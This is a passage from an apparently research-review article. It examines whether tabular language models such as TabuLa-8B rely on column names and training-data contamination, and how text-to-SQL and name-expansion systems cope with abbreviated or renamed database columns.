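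Gorla and Puduppully searched only for datasets with high scores, so they can't show that contaminated tables score higher than others. The Diabetes table suggests that exposure alone does not produce a high score. UniPredict seems to include at least ten copies of it from different Kaggle users, all with the same baseline of 65.1%. The table is so widely copied that T4 very probably contains it too, yet TabuLa-8B's accuracy on the ten copies was only 68% to 71%.

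The results for FlexTab also point to a small effect from exposure to test tables during training. Polewczyk and colleagues compared their model with a version of TabPFN that was trained on artificial data and so could not have been exposed to the test tables. On benchmarks of mostly numerical data, FlexTab's median score was 0.2 percentage points lower than TabPFN's on clean tables and 0.3 lower on contaminated ones. If exposure had helped, FlexTab should have done relatively better on the contaminated tables. But its encoder has only 175 million parameters, compared with TabuLa-8B's 8 billion, so it may be less able to memorise rows.

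When Gorla and Puduppully removed five datasets with documented leakage from the 119 classification datasets, TabuLa-8B's mean lift fell from 6.5 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop may not be entirely due to leakage, because some of the five would be easy even for a model that had not seen them. TabuLa-8B's developers do not appear to have published a reply to the audit.

### A control model trained without tables

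Gorla and Puduppully also asked whether TabuLa-8B's training on tables was necessary. They fine-tuned the same Llama 3 model on 50,000 general instructions and answers, such as a request for health tips, with no tables. They call this model Alpaca, after the instruction dataset. They gave it the same four labelled rows as TabuLa-8B, written in the same way but with a different prompt template.

Alpaca reached 92.2% of TabuLa-8B's accuracy on the 119 classification datasets. That sounds like nearly all of it, but their figures imply that always choosing the most common class would reach about 90%:

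| Model or rule | Mean accuracy | Share of TabuLa-8B's accuracy | Mean lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 47.7% | 75% | −9.4 |
| Most common class | 57.0% | 90% | 0 |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | 92% | +1.6 |
| TabuLa-8B | 63.5% | 100% | +6.5 |

Alpaca's lift was only about a quarter of TabuLa-8B's. The 92.2% figure is based on raw accuracy, so it has the same weakness that Gorla and Puduppully criticise in earlier work.

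A better argument for their view is that general instructions produced 69% of the improvement from Llama 3 to TabuLa-8B. Much of this improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required form. On the Peloton task, Llama 3 was right 0.6% of the time, while choosing a weekday at random would be right about 14% of the time. This suggests that Llama 3 often didn't give a usable answer.

Contamination doesn't explain most of TabuLa-8B's remaining advantage on these datasets. Excluding the five leaked datasets reduced its lead over Alpaca only from 4.9 to 4.1 percentage points. Training on tables therefore seems to have helped somewhat, unless the search missed a good deal of leakage.

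Alpaca did badly on quartile tasks, with a mean lift of 5.6 points compared with 34.0 for TabuLa-8B. Gorla and Puduppully then trained another version, Alpaca+Q, with 10,000 additional examples of quartile tasks from 20 tables, and tested it on the other 26. Its mean lift was 25.8 points. On the 14 datasets outside finance, its mean lift was about the same as TabuLa-8B's (6.7 points compared with 6.5), but on the 12 stock and financial datasets it was 48.2 points, compared with 66.1 for TabuLa-8B.

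They conclude that TabuLa-8B's advantage comes from familiarity with the format and from contaminated price data. This is plausible, but Alpaca+Q was trained on tables, so its results can't show what a model can do without training on tables. Its training tables included gold prices and a company's share prices, so it could have learned to infer one price from another.

The control experiment's own training and test data may also overlap. The 20 training tables included four on insurance costs. On a fifth insurance table, Alpaca+Q was 83.4% accurate, compared with 65.9% for TabuLa-8B and 32.4% for Alpaca. Shared rows could explain Alpaca+Q's higher accuracy, but so could training on similar data.

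Alpaca+Q's results also cast doubt on two of the leakage examples. It was 94.2% accurate on the Peloton task and 96.8% accurate at predicting a Pokémon's type from its name and battle statistics. TabuLa-8B scored about 99% on both. Gorla and Puduppully had found that T4 contained the 98 Pokémon that Alpaca misclassified, with their correct types, and suggested that memorisation gave TabuLa-8B its advantage. But Alpaca+Q came within about two points of TabuLa-8B on that task without training on T4, so most of the necessary knowledge was evidently already in Llama 3.

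### What the audit can establish about column names

Gorla and Puduppully kept the column names in every prompt, so their results don't show how much any of the models relied on those names. Alpaca could have used a name such as "age" or "hours" without any training on tables, because Llama 3 had learned the meaning of such words from ordinary text. TabuLa-8B's developers did change the names in their renaming test, but they didn't compare their model with one trained only on general instructions.

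Researchers could get a clearer answer by combining the two experiments and testing Alpaca and TabuLa-8B, with correct names and with placeholders, on tables collected after both models were trained. If both models lost the same amount of accuracy with placeholders, training on tables probably added little to the ability to use names. If TabuLa-8B lost more, that training probably made it better at using names or more dependent on them. Neither model would have seen the test tables, so recall could not explain the difference.

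## Abbreviated, renamed and ambiguous columns in working databases

Benchmark tables usually have column names that outsiders can understand, but working databases often don't. Many database systems limit the length of a name, and the people who choose the names already know the data. *Columbo* (Cai, Sheen and Doan, 2025) gives examples such as "eDTPh" for an employee's daytime phone number and "GICS_IND_GRP_CD" in a table about industry sectors. A model that relies on column names has to handle names like these and names that later change.

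### Column names in table search

Someone who searches thousands of company tables for employee phone numbers wants the search to use the column names. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction*, a study from November 2026, argues that using the names is legitimate in tasks like table search, because they are part of the table and often carry a column's meaning. A search system normally has the names available whenever someone uses it, so relying on them here is not a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense.

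The study compares methods that turn a whole table into a vector, so that a search system can tell which tables are alike. One of its measures, D1, uses pieces of the same table. Here are two pieces of an invented table of heart patients:

```
piece A    rows 1–5, columns age and blood_pressure            10 cells
piece B    rows 3–7, columns blood_pressure and cholesterol    10 cells
shared     rows 3–5 of blood_pressure                           3 cells

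overlap    3 / (10 + 10 − 3) = 0.18
```

The method converts each piece to a vector and compares pieces by the cosine similarity of their vectors. D1 is the rank correlation between overlap and similarity across many pairs of pieces. It is 1 if pairs that share more cells always have more similar vectors, and about 0 if there is no relation.

HashingSchema, a simple method that uses only column names and data types, had the highest D1 on synthetic data, at 0.59. Renaming the columns col_1, col_2 and so on lowered its D1 by 0.29 on synthetic data but by only 0.07 on real tables. With the same renaming, the D1 of HashingText, which also uses the values, rose by 0.01 on synthetic data and fell by 0.05 on real tables.

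Hashing treats a name as an arbitrary string, so the loss of 0.29 doesn't show that HashingSchema used the meaning of the names. The researchers numbered the columns separately in each piece. In the example, blood pressure would become col_2 in piece A and col_1 in piece B, so the method could no longer match the two. Giving each column the same code in every piece would probably have preserved most of the score. As in the TransTab experiment, the names mainly served to link matching columns.

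Column names can be enough to identify a table if few other tables have the same columns. In a test with 100 real tables, the researchers gave each method a piece of one table and measured how often its first answer was the correct source table. HashingSchema was right 67% of the time and HashingText 66%. On synthetic data, where many tables have nearly identical columns, HashingSchema was right only 10% of the time, compared with 98% for HashingText.

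### When the words no longer match

A legitimate cue can still make a system fragile. If a company renames "country" to "nation" while merging two databases, a system that relied on the old word may fail even though the data are the same. The best evidence on this comes from text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```
question   How many types of government are there in Africa?
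query      SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT government_form) FROM country
           WHERE continent = 'Africa'
```

Text-to-SQL differs from predicting a target because the query has to contain the column names, so a model that doesn't receive them can't write it. The model also has no labelled rows from which to learn what a column called "gf" is useful for. The size of a performance drop in text-to-SQL therefore doesn't indicate how much a prediction model would lose.

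Two early tests modified Spider, a 2018 benchmark whose questions often repeat the column names word for word. For one, Spider-Syn, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021) left the databases alone and put synonyms into the questions, so that "country" might become "nation". *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* reports that the share of the best model's queries that exactly matched the correct ones fell from 69.7% to 48.2%, and from 62.7% to 33.6% for a version without BERT, a pretrained language model. Since the new questions called for the same queries, the models had evidently relied on matching words.

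Gan and colleagues recovered most of the loss without retraining the model. They listed several synonyms for each table and column name, and gave the model whichever one appeared in the question. This raised the best model's score on Spider-Syn to 62.6%. But the list contained the synonyms they had used to build the test, so that score is a best case. With automatically chosen synonyms, the score was 56.0%.

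In *Dr.Spider*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) renamed the columns in the databases and updated the correct queries to match, which is closer to what happens when names change after deployment. They kept only questions whose query used a renamed column. These are the percentages of queries that returned the right result:

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Original names | Abbreviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
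| Picard | 73.0 | 56.5 | 74.9 | 64.7 |
| T5-3B | 64.2 | 41.6 | 66.0 | 50.7 |
| RAT-SQL | 65.7 | 45.4 | 67.0 | 44.2 |

Picard, the strongest model on Spider at the time, lost 16.5 points with synonyms and 10.2 with abbreviations. An abbreviation such as "cntry" keeps some letters of the original word, which may have helped, but RAT-SQL lost slightly more with abbreviations than with synonyms.

Replacing columns with equivalent ones lowered scores much more than renaming them did. When Chang and colleagues replaced, for example, a person's age with the year of birth, or a full name with separate first and last names, Picard's score fell from 88.7% to 43.7%. An organisation that reorganises a database may well rename and replace columns at the same time.

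Abbreviations hurt newer models much less. In *EGREFINE*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the abbreviation test with Qwen3.5-27B in three text-to-SQL systems, and scores fell by 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points. The model probably recognises "cntry" as "country". The systems also used prompts instead of training on Spider, so they had less opportunity to learn to match words. But Spider has been public for years, so the model may have seen the original names.

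### Choosing new names by testing them

EGREFINE repairs column names that might confuse a text-to-SQL system. A language model picks out these names and suggests three replacements for each, based on the neighbouring columns and some sample values. EGREFINE then tests each replacement on questions with known correct queries, and adopts it only if the average accuracy of two text-to-SQL systems rises by at least 5 points on the questions that use that column. The new names appear in a database view, which people can query like a table, and the original table is unchanged.

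These are the results on the abbreviation test, in percent:

| Column names | C3 | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.77 | 80.41 | 63.79 |
| Abbreviated | 70.87 | 76.73 | 59.59 |
| Replaced without testing | 72.34 | 75.85 | 57.17 |
| Replaced after testing | 73.43 | 79.21 | 60.22 |

The tested replacements raised accuracy by 2.56, 2.48 and 0.63 points over the abbreviations. These gains may be too high, because the tool chose the names using C3 and DIN-SQL, and the same benchmark questions were used for choosing and scoring. But when Wang and colleagues used DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL to choose the names instead, C3 gained 4.47 points, so a system can benefit from names it did not help choose.

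Two of the three systems performed worse with the language model's untested first choices than with the abbreviations, so a bad replacement name can evidently do more harm than a cryptic one. Testing led to a different name for 60% to 80% of the columns, depending on the benchmark and models, and most often this was the existing name.

But good names caused some of the harm. When "gf" became "government_form", MAC-SQL rewrote its query for the question about governments in Africa and left out the counting step. MAC-SQL's agents revise one another's work, and clearer names sometimes seem to have triggered unnecessary revisions.

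EGREFINE renamed 28 of the 798 columns in BIRD, a benchmark whose column names had not been altered for the test, and gained between 0.2 and 1.2 points overall. Only 126 of the 1,534 questions used a renamed column. On those, DIN-SQL gained 6.35 points, but C3 lost 1.59 and MAC-SQL lost 3.17. The overall gains of C3 and MAC-SQL therefore came from questions that the renaming should hardly have affected, so those gains look like noise.

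Wang and colleagues also tested C3 on 96 new BIRD questions that they had not used to choose the names. Accuracy rose by 1.04 points, which they note is about five times the gain on the original questions, but it amounts to one more correct answer.

Bad names are not always the main obstacle in a large database. On BEAVER, a benchmark drawn from company data warehouses, the three systems answered at most 8% of 88 questions correctly before any renaming. A typical correct query on BEAVER is more than 3,000 characters long, compared with about 150 on BIRD. With Qwen3.5-27B, EGREFINE renamed no columns. With another model, it renamed four, but the scores of C3 and DIN-SQL did not change.

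A replacement can also pass the test and still be wrong. BIRD includes a database of bank records whose columns have names like A12 and A16. EGREFINE renamed A12 to "population_density" and A16 to "total_population", and each change raised average accuracy on the relevant questions by 0.25. According to the original dataset's documentation, A12 is an unemployment rate and A16 is a number of crimes. Anyone who used the new view for another purpose would mistake crime figures for population figures. The accuracy gains may come from very few questions, since one extra correct answer out of four would raise accuracy by 0.25.

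### Expanding abbreviations

Organisations can also expand abbreviated names without past questions to test the expansions on. *NameGuess* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this as a separate task. Its test set has 9,218 abbreviated column names from the public data of San Francisco, Chicago and Los Angeles, each paired with the full name that a model should recover.

GPT-4 produced exactly the right name for 69.3% of the columns from the abbreviations alone, and for 73.4% when it also saw sample values. People who saw sample values got 43.4% exactly right. The values help because some abbreviations could plausibly mean more than one thing. For example, "E_NAME" looks like "employee name", but it probably means "employer name" if the column contains companies.

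Exact matching counts "picture credit" as wrong if the answer is "photo credit", so Cai and colleagues accepted synonyms from a list they compiled. They also argued that the city data was misleading because it covers everyday subjects and many of its abbreviations are artificial, such as "mmj" for "medical". They collected four more datasets with abbreviations that people had actually used.

Their system, Columbo, gives GPT-4o the name of the table and short summaries of related tables. The model splits each column name into parts, expands the parts separately and joins the results. If the same part has received different expansions in different places, such as "date" and "data" for "dt", the model decides whether one of them should apply everywhere. These are the percentages of correct names:

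| Dataset | NameGuess method | Columbo | Columbo without table names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 73.8 | 87.6 | 83.1 |
| University | 63.2 | 92.2 | 83.5 |
| AdventureWorks | 72.6 | 93.3 | 83.1 |
| Environmental science | 65.3 | 90.7 | 89.4 |

GPT-4o's training data may include parts of two of the four datasets that Cai and colleagues describe as non-public. AdventureWorks is a variation of a sample database that Microsoft released, and the environmental data come from an online repository. The gain on the finance and university data is therefore better evidence that the method works on a company's own tables.

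The table's name can clarify an abbreviation that is misleading on its own. GPT-4o might expand "RUSS_CD" to "Russian code", but given the table name RUSSELL_INDEX, it can correctly produce "Russell code", after the stock market index. Columbo doesn't use the values in the table because many organisations can't share them for privacy reasons.

An error rate of 7% to 12% would still leave one or two wrong names in a typical table of 20 columns. Some of these would be harmless differences in wording that the synonym list missed, and newer models than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes. But a wrong name like "Russian code" is plausible enough that the next model to read the table couldn't tell from the name itself that it was wrong.

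### A column called "BP"

Suppose a lender sells mortgages with life insurance and wants to predict which customers' families will make a claim. One column has the name "BP":

```
as stored              age = 58, BP = 145, term = 20
possible expansion     age = 58, blood_pressure = 145, term = 20
possible expansion     age = 58, margin_in_basis_points = 145, term = 20
```

A value of 145 could be a somewhat high systolic blood pressure recorded by an insurer, or an interest margin of 145 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which is 1.45%. The other values in the column might show which it is, because a margin of 20 or 400 basis points is possible, but a mortgage applicant would not have a systolic blood pressure of 20.

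Let's say the column really holds interest margins. A model that reads it as blood pressure predicts a 12% chance of a claim for this customer, and a model that reads it as a margin predicts 4%. If the model sees only "BP" and considers blood pressure 60% likely, it can average the two:

```
BP left as it is                     0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 4% = 8.8%
BP expanded to "blood_pressure"      12%
BP expanded to "margin..."           4%
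```

The wrong expansion increases the error from 4.8 percentage points to 8. The tool that expanded the name may have given that expansion only a 60% probability, but the new name doesn't include this figure, so the prediction model uses the expansion as if it were certain. The model then starts with a strong prior about the wrong quantity, and its predictions would probably improve more slowly with labelled rows than they would with a neutral name. Training a model to depend less on names should limit the added error.

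One way to preserve uncertainty about a column's meaning is to keep the original name and add a description, such as "BP: possibly blood pressure". Wang and colleagues evaluated descriptions in text-to-SQL, but theirs did not express uncertainty. Adding them to the abbreviated names raised C3's accuracy by 1.65 points, compared with 2.63 for EGREFINE's new names and 3.86 for both together. Unlike the descriptions, the new names had the advantage of having been tested.

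None of these studies measured whether expanded names improve the prediction of a target. The closest evidence is from the ConTextTab experiment, where longer, more informative names brought no clear gain, but the original names weren't cryptic abbreviations. An organisation could test expanded names on its own table by borrowing EGREFINE's rule and adopting them only if they improve predictions on labelled rows that the model hasn't seen. But names matter most when there are only a handful of labelled rows, which is too few for this test. In that case it is safer to ask whoever maintains the database what "BP" means.
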